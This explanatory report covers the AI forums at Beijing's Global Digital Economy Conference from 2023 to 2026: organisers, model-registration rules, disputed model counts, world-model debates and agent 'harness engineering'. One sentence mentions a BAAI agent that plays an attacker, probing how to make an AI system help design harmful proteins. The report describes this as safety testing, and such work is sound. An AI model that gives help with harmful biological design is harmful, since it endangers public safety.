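# The AI and large-model forums at Beijing's Global Digital Economy Conference

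## What the conference is and where artificial intelligence fits in it

The Global Digital Economy Conference (全球数字经济大会) is a yearly policy and trade event in Beijing. The first edition opened on 2 August 2021, and all later ones have been in July. The city government runs it with national ministries, and officials, companies and research institutes use it to release plans, statistics and products. Some sessions deal with artificial intelligence. Their official names change from year to year, so this report calls them all "AI forums".

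### Hosts, purpose and programme

The conference's co-hosts in 2021 were the Beijing city government, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning body), the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to China Daily's *Global digital economy conference kicks off in Daxing* (2021). For 2023, Xinhua's *Participants see great opportunities in digital economy at conference in Beijing* (2023) lists the China Association for Science and Technology in place of the planning commission. Yuan's *Beijing sets out digital economy evolution* (2025) reports that the United Nations Development Programme became a co-host in 2025. The Cyberspace Administration matters most for what follows because it also decides which AI models may serve the Chinese public.

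The conference exists to promote Beijing's goal, set in 2021, of becoming a "global benchmark city" for the digital economy, a phrase that was part of the first edition's theme. Cai Qi, then the city's Communist Party secretary, told the opening ceremony that Beijing would build a supercomputing centre and a data exchange, and would help to write international rules, according to the Beijing municipal government's *First Global Digital Economy Conference Kicks off in Beijing* (2021). The city published its implementation plan for the goal at the same event. It defines "digital economy" broadly, and by its own count the sector grew from 35.2% of Beijing's GDP in 2015 to 41.6% in 2022 and 45% in 2024. On the last day of the 2025 edition, the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, a local institute, ranked Beijing second in the world as a digital-economy benchmark, the status the city had set as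 its own goal.

The only figures for the event's size come from the organisers. Xinhua's *2026 Global Digital Economy Conference kicks off in Beijing* (2026) gives the organising committee's totals since 2021: more than 10,000 companies, 150,000 participants and 500 published "outcomes". That would average 25,000 to 30,000 participants per edition. Xinhua does not explain what counts as an outcome, and the word could cover anything from a white paper to a signed agreement. Foreign attendance is much smaller, at just over 300 guests in 2025 according to Yuan.

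The conference has always combined a few ceremonial events with many smaller forums. In 2021 there were more than 20 parallel forums across four venues. The 2023 edition had an opening ceremony, a main forum, six summit forums, six special events and an unstated number of smaller sessions, according to Beijing Daily's *Yin Li Delivers Opening Address at Global Digital Economy Conference 2023* (2023). In 2024 the organisers adopted the formula "1+6+3+N". Beijing Daily's *2024 Global Digital Economy Conference Commences* (2024) lists these parts as the opening ceremony and main forum, counted together; six high-level forums; an experience week, a "Digital Night" and a session for releasing achievements; and everything else. The 2025 edition had 46 forums, on subjects including AI, digital security and healthcare, according to Yuan's *Tech showcase engages crowd amid high-level dialogues at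 conference* (2025). The formula for 2026 was "1+1+N", which Wang (2026), in *2026全球数字经济大会将呈现一场“数字盛宴”*, explains as one opening ceremony, one main forum on "digital-friendly" cities, and an open number of thematic forums and year-round events. The N included AI, digital talent and industrial digitalisation.

AI had a modest place in the first two editions. The city government's account of 2021 mentions no AI forum. The 2022 edition, whose displays featured the metaverse, virtual reality and holograms, held one on 28 July, titled "AI driving future industries". Huanqiu's *北京人工智能产业联盟专家顾问委员会成立,助力建设全球领先AI策源地* (2022) reports that an expert committee for the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance was inaugurated there, chaired by Zhao Qinping of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The alliance had been founded by 36 companies in June 2021 under the guidance of the city's economy and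 information technology bureau. Large models (大模型), the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, did not dominate the agenda until the AI summit of 2023.

### Zhipu, BAAI and CAICT

Zhipu is a Beijing company that develops the GLM family of large models. Its shares trade in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. Beijing Daily's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) describes it as the world's first listed company whose core business is general-purpose large models.

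The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院) is a research institute that builds its own large models. It began with the WuDao (悟道) series and has moved on to Wujie (悟界), which it intends for robots and other uses in the physical world. BAAI's director is Wang Zhongyuan.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, publishes statistics and standards. Its most visible contribution to the conference is its statistics on the global digital economy, which it released there in a white paper in 2021 and another in 2024.

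The timing of BAAI's launches gives some idea of how much weight the July event carries among Beijing's developers. On 12 June 2026, less than three weeks before the Global Digital Economy Conference opened, the institute launched a model for predicting physical states, a model for controlling robots and four agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) at its own conference, as Zheng (2026) reported in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*. One agent helps doctors read heart scans. Another simulates an attacker, looking for ways to make an AI system help design harmful proteins.

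The Zhongguancun Forum, named after the technology district in Beijing's Haidian area, is a second rival for attention. It dates from 2007, and China Daily's *Innovative products, new tech highlighted at 2021 ZGC Forum* (2021) calls it an important national platform for innovation. BAAI showed WuDao again there in September 2021, according to AMiner's *洞察 AI 前沿情报* (2021), a monthly digest of AI news. China's ethical norms for AI came out at the same forum. Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, said in an interview (Schwarzman College's *薛澜*) that the forum was chosen because it was the country's best-known on technological innovation, so the norms would spread most widely from there. Developers with new models and ministries with new rules thus have at least two other events in Beijing where they can present them, and what BAAI shows in July may well have been shown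 once already.

### How a model gets registered

Most of the figures that Beijing's officials now quote are counts of registered models. The legal basis for registration is the Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), which are dated 10 July 2023 and took effect on 15 August. Six other bodies agreed to the measures, including the ministries of education, science and public security.

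Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The Measures do not cover a company or university that develops a model and keeps it in-house. Article 17 adds requirements for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in the translation that AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator under older rules on recommendation algorithms.

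Article 17 does not speak of registering a *model*. The regulators built that procedure on top of it, and it runs separately from the algorithm filing. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the steps:

1. The provider notifies the provincial office of the internet regulator and obtains a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents. These include the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
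3. It assesses its own service, writes the security assessment report and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office checks the papers and tests the model. If the model fails, the provider revises the papers or adjusts the model and tries again. If it passes, the office sends the case up to the national regulator.
6. The national regulator reviews the papers a second time and makes its own technical review. Success brings a filing number; failure means a fresh application.

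Some test accounts have the provider's extra content controls switched on, and others have them switched off. Presumably the accounts without the controls are meant to let officials see the model's unfiltered output.

The Measures do not specify what the security assessment should cover. A non-binding technical document of February 2024 set out requirements for training data, for the model and for safety measures around it. Jia, in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, calls it the first time that a national body in China had said what such an assessment should cover and by what standard. A national standard with the same three headings followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. It has an annex on the main risks in training data and generated content and a longer one on assessment methods. In *Cybersecurity Technology*,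 a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the translators say it is unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts, such as keeping personal data and unlicensed copyrighted work out of training sets, while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so fast.

Article 4 of the Measures sets out the content rules, which ban, among other things, incitement to overturn the socialist system, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. A provider that breaks the Measures risks a warning or an order to correct the fault, and in serious cases suspension of the service. A filing number means that a service has passed a review of its data, outputs and controls. None of the documents in the Guangzhou guide measures how capable a model is, so a weak model can also receive a filing number.

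A company that builds a product by calling somebody else's registered model through a programming interface needs only a short filing, which Chinese officials call *dengji* (登记), instead of the full filing, *beian* (备案). The provincial office handles the short filing, and the company does not have to submit a security assessment report. English-language reports use "registered" for both, which causes some confusion below. From here on, "registered model" means a model with a full filing, and "short filing" means *dengji*.

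### What the model counts mean

Officials at the July 2023 conference spoke of more than 80 large models, about half of them from Beijing. They were presumably counting any model a developer had announced, because the Interim Measures, under which models are now registered, were not yet in force.

Xinhua's *China home to over one-third of world's AI large language models* (2024) reports that a July 2024 CAICT white paper put the number of large language models worldwide at 1,328. China's share was 36%, which implies about 478 models and was second to that of the United States. The article does not give CAICT's criterion for counting models. Such a count can change a good deal depending on whether three sizes of one model count once or three times, and whether it includes research models with no public service.

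In July 2025 Yuan reported that Beijing businesses had "launched" 132 large language models, 35% of the national total, which would mean about 377 nationwide.

China did not lose a hundred models in a year, as the figures would imply if they were one series. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the regulator's totals of 748 services with a full filing at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. That puts the total at 302 at the end of 2024, so 377 is about what one would expect for a count of registered models in the first half of 2025. Despite the word "launched", the July 2025 figure was most likely a count of registrations, while CAICT's was a survey of models in existence. Mixing the two counts also gives the wrong percentage, since 132 out of 478 is 28%, not 35%.

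Beijing's later claims are easier to check. A white paper from the city's science commission counted 183 registered models in November 2025. In January 2026 Mayor Yin Yong told the municipal legislature that Beijing had "consistently ranked highest nationwide", according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). That same month, Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) put the number at over 200 (its breakdowns add up to 201) and Beijing's national share at 30%. But 201 is 27% of the regulator's national total of 748. The newspaper also put Beijing's share of full and short filings combined at 35%, while the regulator's totals give 29%. The newspaper may simply have used a national total two or three months out of date, which would produce both gaps at the 2025 pace of registration.

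Beijing's 35% share in July 2025 counted only models, while its 35% share in January 2026 also included products with a short filing. For models alone, the city's share had fallen to 30% by its own calculation, even though its number of models had risen by half. Developers had built only 92 of the 201 models independently. The other 109 were versions of models already on the register, fine-tuned with further training for a particular use.

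By 31 October 2026, the national register held 1,245 services with a full filing, 497 more than ten months earlier, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Short filings, which cover products that run on another company's model, more than doubled over the same period, from 435 to 955. These products therefore account for a growing part of any share that combines the two types of filing, as Beijing's 35% did in January.

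## The AI Summit of July 2023

The AI Summit, the conference's AI forum, took place on 2 July 2023. Beijing Daily reported that the conference itself opened on the evening of 4 July. The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) had listed AI among the topics of that year's six summit forums. China's rush to build large models had begun a few months earlier, and Baidu, Alibaba and the security company 360 had each launched one that year.

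### Organisers and speakers

The fullest English account of the summit comes from one of its organisers, JW Insights, a Chinese company that publishes news and data on the technology industry. In *JW Insights will be the organizer of the AI Summit*, Li (2023) announced the company's role in June and invited AI companies, academics and investors to get in touch. After the event, in *AI experts and corporate CEOs share their latest insights and progress*, Kate Yuan (2023) called JW Insights the co-organiser, without naming the other organisers. The company also signed one of the ten projects announced that day. Its articles are probably a good guide to who spoke, but its claim of more than 3 million online viewers deserves more caution. Its reporters mention no disagreement among the speakers.

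Kate Yuan lists 13 speakers and a panel of five, none from BAAI. The institute had held its own conference in June, where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke by video. In a newspaper interview that July, *Large models to be key infrastructure in future* (Cheng, 2023), Huang Tiejun, who then headed BAAI, said that large models would become infrastructure for the whole of society, like water and electricity, and that no company could keep a closed monopoly on them.

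Jiang Guangzhi of Beijing's economy and information technology bureau said that the city had the best foundations, the most concentrated talent and about half of the country's 80-odd large models, and that it was working on policies to increase computing power. That month the bureau also promised more than 40 million yuan ($5.6 million) in a first batch of subsidies for AI companies, according to China Daily's *Country to boost policies, develop national standards for LLM technology* (2023).

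Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, talked about the company's work on large models and highlighted ChatGLM2, a series of chatbot models it had just launched. Kate Yuan covers the talk in one sentence and gives no model sizes, test scores or prices, so the account shows that Zhipu was promoting the series in July 2023 but not how good the models were.

Chen Shangyi, secretary-general of the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, said that large language models already matched or exceeded humans in many tasks. But two weeks before the summit, Nanhai Today (2023), a newspaper in southern China, had reported that Baidu's chatbot and other Chinese models still trailed GPT-4 in language understanding, knowledge and the completeness of their answers.

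Several companies talked about the equipment and services behind large models. Zhou Mingyao of Huawei described a "self-controllable" computing platform, which in Chinese industrial policy means a platform that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Yan Zhijie, who ran Alibaba's speech laboratory, expected cloud computing and AI together to upgrade many industries. Zhang Xin of China Telecom reported on the company's computing power, algorithms and models. Wei Kai of CAICT presented a system of standards for large models, but Kate Yuan does not describe its contents.

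Fang Han, chief executive of the internet company Kunlun Tech, presented AI-generated music for cultural tourism. Tang Wenbin, co-founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, described an AI tracing system to help protect intangible cultural heritage. Zhou Bowen, founder of the start-up Frontis, argued that AI would be more valuable collaborating with people than competing with them.

According to *Foundation models expected to lead the new industrial revolution* (Yang, 2023), Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University thought that models combining text with images, speech and even touch might be a stronger base than text-only models. Zhu also spoke about security risks, and the legal scholar Li Aijun spoke about training data. A later section covers both topics.

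### Zhou Hongyi on the enterprise market

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, is the only speaker whose argument is on record in any detail. He argued in a keynote that the real opportunity for large models lay in selling to companies. Gao (2023) reported the speech at length for JW Insights in *Founder of Chinese internet security company 360 sees real opportunity*.

Zhou expected large models to become as common as databases, which run in phones, cars, companies and government offices. China Daily's *Quotable quotes at the 2023 Global Digital Economy Conference* (2023) records his prediction that the future would be a "dance of 10,000 models" instead of a "battle of 100 models". Zhou also said that models must be "generalized", which in context meant that they had to reach every household and industry, not that one model should do everything.

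Zhou saw four obstacles to using public large models inside companies:

1. They know little about any one industry and have no connection to a company's internal operations.
2. A company that trains a public model on its internal know-how may leak it.
3. Nobody can guarantee that what they write is trustworthy.
4. Training and running a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the numerical values that a model learns, costs a great deal.

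The talk offered five remedies. Developers should train models on data from the relevant industry, and then on the expertise of the individual company. They should combine several specialised models instead of using one for every task. They should build smaller models, which cost less and can run in more places. Companies should run the models on systems they control, so that their data stays inside the company. Yang reports that Zhou thought office work was the best place to start, and named analysis for decision-making, searches of company knowledge, office collaboration and customer service.

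Zhou had a commercial interest, since 360 is a security company with its own large model, and small private models that keep customers' secrets are an obvious product for it. But the obstacles were real, and most remained a year later. In *北京市人工智能大模型行业应用分析报告*, Beijing's science and technology commission (2024) surveyed how organisations in the city used large models. It found that computing power was short, data protection was unresolved and false answers were common enough to hold back wider use. It cited a leak at Samsung, whose chip division had exposed equipment measurements and notes of internal meetings by using ChatGPT.

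Zhou's five remedies help least with the third obstacle. Training on industry data may reduce a model's errors, but none of the remedies makes it reliable. By 2024, many developers had their models look up documents before answering. According to the science commission's report, this reduced false answers but did not eliminate them.

The remedies can also conflict. A hospital that runs a model on its own premises keeps patient records in-house but has to buy and maintain the computers, which the report describes as extremely expensive. Banks that insist on private systems have trouble keeping a model's knowledge up to date. Smaller models reduce the computing costs but don't make it easier to keep that knowledge current.

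Zhou was right that specialised models would multiply. More than half of Beijing's registered models in January 2026 were fine-tuned versions of others. It is harder to say whether companies turned out to be the "real" market. Beijing Daily reported that the city's main AI companies had by then served more than 30,000 institutions and that its leading models had 1.439 billion registered users, but neither figure shows where the revenue came from. The user total is larger than China's population, so it must count accounts rather than people.

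### The partnership plan

The summit's main business announcement was a second batch of 63 partners in the partnership plan, Beijing's programme for connecting model developers with suppliers, customers and investors. The plan itself was already six weeks old, although Kate Yuan (2023), in *Beijing municipal government departments have taken the lead*, reports that the city announced it at the summit. The economy and information technology bureau and two other agencies had unveiled it on 19 May with 39 partners, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models* (2023), and on 22 May w.media's *Beijing Collaborates with Major Tech Firms to Boost AI Technology* (2023) covered the launch. The announcement of a second batch also implies that the plan already had partners. Kate Yuan calls the programme an "AIGC" (AI-generated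 content) partnership, while the earlier reports call it "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but it is almost certainly the same one.

The plan groups partners by whether they provide computing power, large models, data, applications or investment. Alibaba Cloud was one of the first two computing-power partners. Baidu, Alibaba Group and 360 joined as model developers. Companies can join by invitation or application. The target was more than ten commercial applications of large models a year in what the plan calls key scenarios.

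Nanhai Today reported that Beijing would reserve computing power for model developers and for start-ups with urgent needs, and would release datasets for medicine, education, government services and office tools. The city also planned a public computing centre for AI. Officials told the newspaper that the plan was meant especially to address complaints that too few organisations were opening their operations to large models and that the available data was poor.

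The two batches add up to 102 partners, but the bureau gave the total as 103 in its December review of the year for China Electronics News (2023). The number of separate companies may be lower. Kate Yuan names Baidu in the second batch although it was already in the first, and Alibaba appeared twice in May, once for its cloud business and once for its models. A company may count once for each role.

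The plan's original target was ten applications a year, but it is unclear whether the partners met it, because the bureau's review reports partners and data but not the number of applications. By then the bureau aimed to foster 100 companies with specialised models, 1,000 partners and 1,000 applications in 2024. The city announced a 2024 edition of the plan that February, at a separate AI industry conference where 24 companies also founded an alliance for large-model applications, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Second Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation and Development Conference Held* (2024). In July 2024, 14 months after the original target was set, a broader "AI+" plan set targets of 100 industry-specific products and 1,000 successful cases by the end of 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Launch 100 Excellent Industry-Specific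 LLM Products Next Year* (2024).

### Ten projects, 18 datasets and a government model

Partners in the plan signed ten cooperation projects at the summit to bring large models into traditional businesses. Kate Yuan describes only one, JW Insights' JiweiGPT. The company was developing it for the information and communications industry, using its own collection of policy documents, investment data and analysis. JiweiGPT was meant to write articles and advertising copy, answer customers' questions, and generate images and video.

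The signing showed an intention to carry out the ten projects, but there is no follow-up on record. Neither the bureau's review of 2023 nor the science commission's report of 2024 mentions JiweiGPT or the projects as a group. The projects are easy to confuse with ten "exemplary application cases" that a different agency, the science commission, had published days before the summit. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Practical Applications of Large AI Models Launched in Beijing* (2023) describes those cases, which covered areas such as city management, medicine and finance.

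The 18 training datasets came from ten companies and institutions and included a collection of People's Daily articles and another of national laws and regulations. Kate Yuan gives their total size as "more than 500T". The "T" almost certainly means terabytes rather than trillions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), because the bureau's December review gives the size of the plan's datasets as 1,152TB.

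Even in terabytes, the figure is oddly large for a collection whose two named examples are text. A Chinese character usually takes up three bytes, so 500 terabytes of plain text would be more than 160 trillion characters. Newspaper articles and laws total far less than that, so most of the data was probably images, audio or video. The size therefore gives little idea of how useful the data was for training a chatbot.

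The dataset programme continued after the summit, and its total more than doubled in the next five months. In 2025 the city offered up to 500,000 yuan to a company or institute that opened a training dataset to the public for the first time, according to the city's application guide. By June 2026 the economy and information technology bureau was publishing lists of data that developers wanted. The third list that year began with world models, which learn to predict how a scene changes, and embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. Developers asked for first-person video of hands handling objects and force readings from robot grippers.

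Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) puts the national total at more than 1,565 petabytes, about 3,000 times the volume Beijing announced at the summit. None of these sources identifies a model trained on the original 18 datasets.

Finally, the city's government services administration announced a large model for government services that covered consultation, question answering and search. Kate Yuan calls it the country's first. If so, others soon followed. CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) lists more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments had put to use.

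There is no record of what happened to the summit model, but the city was still working on the same task in 2024. The government services and data bureau used a competition organised by the science commission that year to ask companies for a model that could accurately answer the public's questions about official procedures. This suggests that the 2023 model had not done the job well. The commission's report on the competition concluded that large models could not give the public precise answers in the short term. They misunderstood questions and relied on outdated policies, and officials had more explaining to do after each wrong answer. The report recommended that civil servants use the models internally first.

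In late 2025 the city tried again with a draft plan, the Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市全面深化“一网通办” 推进政务服务数智化发展行动计划（2026—2027年）*. It proposes a single knowledge base for all government services and a series of agents, each advising the public on one specialised field. According to the draft's explanatory note, the plan also includes an AI assistant for the staff who answer the city's telephone hotline.

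## The AI forums of 2024, 2025 and 2026

### 2024 and 2025

The best record of AI at the 2024 conference covers its exhibition. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Global Digital Economy Conference 2024 Held in Beijing* (2024) describes displays by nearly 80 companies at the China National Convention Center and names no AI forum. More than ten companies showed uses of large models in a dedicated area. The two examples given, high-definition image decoding and iris devices based on virtual reality, don't obviously depend on a large model. The metaverse still had its own area, where visitors could send an avatar to collect coupons in a virtual shopping park or explore archaeological sites.

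In 2025 the organisers used AI to run parts of the event. Doubao, ByteDance's large model, provided simultaneous interpretation, and AI wrote, composed and sang the song in a music video for the opening ceremony, as Yuan reported. On 4 July, CAICT and an association of communications companies ran a forum on AI in companies, according to Huanqiu's *2025全球数字经济大会“数字原生大会暨企业智能化论坛”在京召开*. Tang Jianguo, a deputy director of the city's economy and information technology bureau, spoke, and CAICT's chief expert, Xu Heyuan, presented AI, data and cloud computing as a single new paradigm for business. The organisers announced that 24 products or projects, some for building agents, had passed an assessment. It is hard to tell how demanding the assessment was without the number of entrants.

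Coverage of the 2025 conference also mentions BAAI's Emu3 and Zhipu's AutoGLM, but apparently only as examples of products developed in Beijing. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *How to Build a Benchmark City for the Global Digital Economy?* includes Emu3, which it calls a multimodal world model, and a version of the agent AutoGLM in a passage on the city's industry. It does not report a launch of either at the event. The newspaper also describes Beijing's 132 large models as "registered", whereas Yuan had written "launched".

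### The forum of 3 July 2026

The 2026 conference had more than 50 forums. The main one on AI, the Artificial Intelligence Integration, Application and Development Forum (人工智能融合应用发展论坛), took place on 3 July at the China National Convention Center in Beijing's Chaoyang district. The economy and information technology bureau and the government of Chaoyang organised it, according to China Science Daily's *2026全球数字经济大会人工智能融合应用发展论坛在京举办* (2026). The Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance was one of five co-organisers.

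*产业大咖与00后AI原生代共话数创未来* (Zhang Xiaoxia 张晓霞, 2026) gives the fullest list of speakers. Whole sentences from it also appear in China Science Daily, whose photograph came from the organisers, so both newspapers probably worked from the same press release. Most speakers get one sentence, and neither article mentions any disagreement. The only published transcript is of remarks by Zhang Yutao, a co-founder of the model developer Moonshot AI. Remarks that Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI and Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University made elsewhere that summer help explain their reasoning.

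### World models and robots

World models were one of the forum's main subjects. A world model predicts what would happen if a robot took a given action in its present situation, so the robot can compare several actions before moving and choose the one with the best predicted result. Many robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which goes straight from a camera image and an instruction to a movement. Wei Yingzi (韦英姿, 2026) reports in *WAIC观察｜都在谈世界模型，说的是一回事吗？* that Zhang Zhengyou, Tencent's chief scientist, said in Shanghai two weeks after the Beijing forum that vision-language-action models cannot predict.

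Wang Zhongyuan told the Beijing forum that the next generation of world models was very likely a key route to a breakthrough in the "embodied brain", the software that lets a robot perceive, plan and move. Embodied AI companies in China raised 43.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and more than half of that money went to companies working on this software, according to China Electronics News's *具身大脑，缘何最“吸金”？* (2026). Companies that mainly build robot bodies got 12.8%.

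Wang had explained the idea at BAAI's own conference in June, which Guo Tian (2026) covered in *智源大会最清醒的一句话*. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and Wang thought a world model should learn by predicting the next physical state. A person who sees a coffee cup at the edge of a table knows what will happen if it slips, and a machine that controls a robot needs the same foresight.

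Wang also insisted that a model that generates video is not a world model. Such a model learns what films look like, and films often show things defying gravity. Its training data include a great deal of science fiction, so it can produce a convincing film of pigs flying beside an aeroplane.

He sorted existing work into four groups, according to what each puts at the centre:

- language, as in models that connect text with images and actions;
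- pixels, as in video generators such as OpenAI's Sora;
- three-dimensional structure, as in the scenes that the American company World Labs generates;
- visual representations, as in the JEPA models of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which predict a compressed description of an image instead of the image itself.

BAAI was trying a fifth approach, which compresses text, images and video into one shared numerical space and predicts changes there. Wang admitted that it did not fully work yet and expected the whole field to need at least several more years. The institute was preparing a test of household tasks such as opening a fridge, a washing machine or a microwave. Their doors open in different ways, and a robot should also know not to put an iron bowl in the microwave.

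Zhu Jun, who also founded the video-generation company Shengshu, was more optimistic about video. Zhu argued at the forum that the hardest learning objective leads a model to the deepest understanding, and that this was an important reason video generators had become commercial products. The press accounts don't explain the argument further, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A model can label a clip "pouring water" just by recognising a jug and a glass, but to generate the next few seconds it must also get the stream, the rising water and the movement of the hand right.

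The flying pigs are a problem for this argument. A video generator learns to produce footage like its training data, so a harder objective may teach it more about footage without making its physics reliable. Zhang Lihua of Fudan University, who helped create the PhysX physics engine, made a similar point to Wei Yingzi. Watching many videos can give a model a sort of physical intuition, but that intuition does not hold in every case. Some of what a robot needs, such as the force of a grip, can't be seen in a video.

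Zhu Zheng, chief scientist of the world-model company GigaAI, spoke at the Beijing forum and then joined a panel of six companies in Shanghai on 19 July. Huxiu's *六条路线，一个共识* (2026) reports that the panel criticised tests that reward a model for attractive pictures. Zhu preferred to measure how often a real robot succeeds at many tasks after seeing only a few examples of each. The panel also discussed the cost of reliability, which doubles with each step from 90% success to 99% and then to 99.9%. A robot with a 90% success rate may make a good demonstration, but in a factory it would fail about once in every ten attempts.

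By September, Zhu Jun's team had included action in its own definition of a general world model, which should understand, imagine and act, according to Synced's *世界模型到底是什么？李飞飞、朱军等如何解读？* (2026). The team set out five levels of progress and judged that existing systems had reached the first three. Its robot model Motus2 trained on about 130,000 hours of first-person recordings of people and more than 100 hours of robot movements. This training brings Zhu closer to Wang's position, since the model now learns from actions as well as pictures.

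The ratio also reflects how scarce robot data is. Chatbot developers could start with text that people had already written, but somebody has to operate a robot to record its movements. The forum held a separate panel on the problem, where Wang Sheng, a partner at the investment firm Innoangel, questioned five specialists. Yang Haibo of Lightwheel, a company that makes simulated training data, gave a talk on simulation as one possible solution. Simulation is cheaper than operating real robots. However, Xu Huazhe, founder of another robot company, warned in Wei Yingzi's article that when a world model generates the simulation, the robot may learn the model's peculiarities instead of how the real world behaves.

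Wei Yingzi also found that nearly every company defined a world model as whatever it was already building. One investor described a robot company that pitched practical applications early in the year and world models three months later. The term's prominence at the Beijing forum is therefore weak evidence of technical progress. Wang's planned household test and Zhu Zheng's success rates would be better evidence, because changing a definition would not affect the results.

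### Agents and harness engineering

Zhang Yutao's talk was about the software around a model. Chaoyong AI's *月之暗面联合创始人张宇韬* (2026), the transcript, divides the recent history of large models into three periods:

1. In 2023 a model could take in only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so developers concentrated on wording a request precisely. This was prompt engineering.
2. By 2024 the limit had grown to 128,000 tokens and in some cases more than a million. Developers could add documents and descriptions of tools, and the main task became choosing and organising that information. This was context engineering.
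3. In 2026 models could work on a task for an hour or more. Developers now had to build an environment in which a model could act, see the result and continue. Zhang called this harness engineering.

The later methods include the earlier ones. A harness still needs a clear request and well-chosen information.

Zhang described an agent as a simple loop. The model reads the current state of the task, selects a next step and carries it out. The software then checks whether the task is complete and, if it isn't, runs the loop again. After an error, the agent tries to recover or prompts a person for help. A programmer would recognise this as a "while" loop. Zhang's first rule was to keep it no more complicated than necessary.

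The other rules concern what goes into the loop. The most important information must be in the model's context. Each tool needs an unambiguous description, like a programming interface, because a poor description makes the model's work harder. There is no perfect way to handle memory. A developer can keep everything, which eventually fills the available space, or summarise and filter. Zhang described the choice as a balance between consistency and creativity.

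Zhang took up a point Zhu Jun had made earlier in the day about the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which use more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. Developers often add scaffolding to help a model with something it can't yet do. Zhang said this scaffolding becomes a burden as the model improves, and developers should remove it.

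The example was a small model that makes a preliminary decision before a much larger one runs. If the small model is right nine times in ten and the large one cannot correct its mistakes, the system fails at least one time in ten, however good the large model becomes. It would be better to let the large model make the first decision too.

This advice makes sense for scaffolding that compensates for a weakness, but less so for limits on what an agent may do, since a more capable agent can also do more damage. Zhang seemed to accept this difference, having also called for a safe environment in which people could trust the agent not to ruin things. Zhang judged an agent's value by how confidently people could leave it to work alone, but gave no way to tell whether that confidence was justified and no failure rates for Moonshot's own agents.

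Speakers at another session on the same day, "AI Isn't Mysterious" (AI不神秘), put more of the blame on the customers. The panel asked whether companies' agents were useful or going unused. The speakers agreed that poor digital foundations were the main reason some agents produced nothing of value, according to China.com's *聚焦企业级人工智能落地 2026全球数字经济大会“AI不神秘”专场在京举行* (2026), a promotional article. Old and new systems often do not share data, and managers treat agents as isolated tools. A better harness would not help much if an agent still could not reach the company's records. Fu Qiang, who founded an industrial AI company, added that factories can't tolerate a model that invents facts.

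Fang Han of Kunlun Tech argued that investors and companies were underestimating agents that produce text, images, music and video. Once generating content is almost free, Fang said, value returns to the "control plane", which lies in the workflow. If anyone can generate a hundred video clips for next to nothing, the clips are worth little. Customers will presumably pay for help choosing among them, keeping a character consistent from scene to scene and turning the result into a finished film.

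The weakness in Fang's argument is that a workflow may be scaffolding too. If Zhang is right, better models will take over many of the steps that developers now design by hand, and companies that sell those steps will lose their advantage. Fang's argument works best for things a better model does not replace, such as a customer's own archive or the authority to approve a film. Kunlun itself was expanding into other areas. In Shanghai two weeks later, Fang called 2026 the first year of the world model, and Wei Yingzi describes the company as moving from video and music towards world models and robots.

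In 2023 Zhou Hongyi of 360 had advised companies to combine several specialised models. This time Zhou said that businesses used to buy software, and that success would now depend on who was better at directing and organising AI.

### What the organisers announced

Companies launched or exhibited "more than 80" technologies, products and solutions for the first time at the forum, but Zhang Xiaoxia names none of them. Before the conference, Xinhua had reported that its launch platform would feature world models, humanoid robots and simulation technology, but that platform covered the whole conference, not just the forum. Some of the products exhibited for the first time may also have already been on sale. The figure therefore mainly indicates how busy the forum was.

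Beijing also released its plan for "model-data resonance" (模数共振). The national programme behind it comes from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Data Administration. The idea is to develop data and models together for use in industry. Better factory data, for example, should produce more useful models, and using those models should show which data is still missing. The plan commits the city government, but China Science Daily reports only its general aim, with no budget, deadline or number of datasets against which to measure progress.

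The Beijing data exchange, a marketplace for data, signed a separate agreement with Lightwheel, Siemens and Yuanche Taichu (渊澈太初). The four agreed to use data to support world models and to help AI companies overcome barriers to obtaining it. Lightwheel's business suggests that it would supply simulated data, and Siemens has long experience of factories, but neither newspaper says which companies will provide data and which will buy it, or gives a volume or price.

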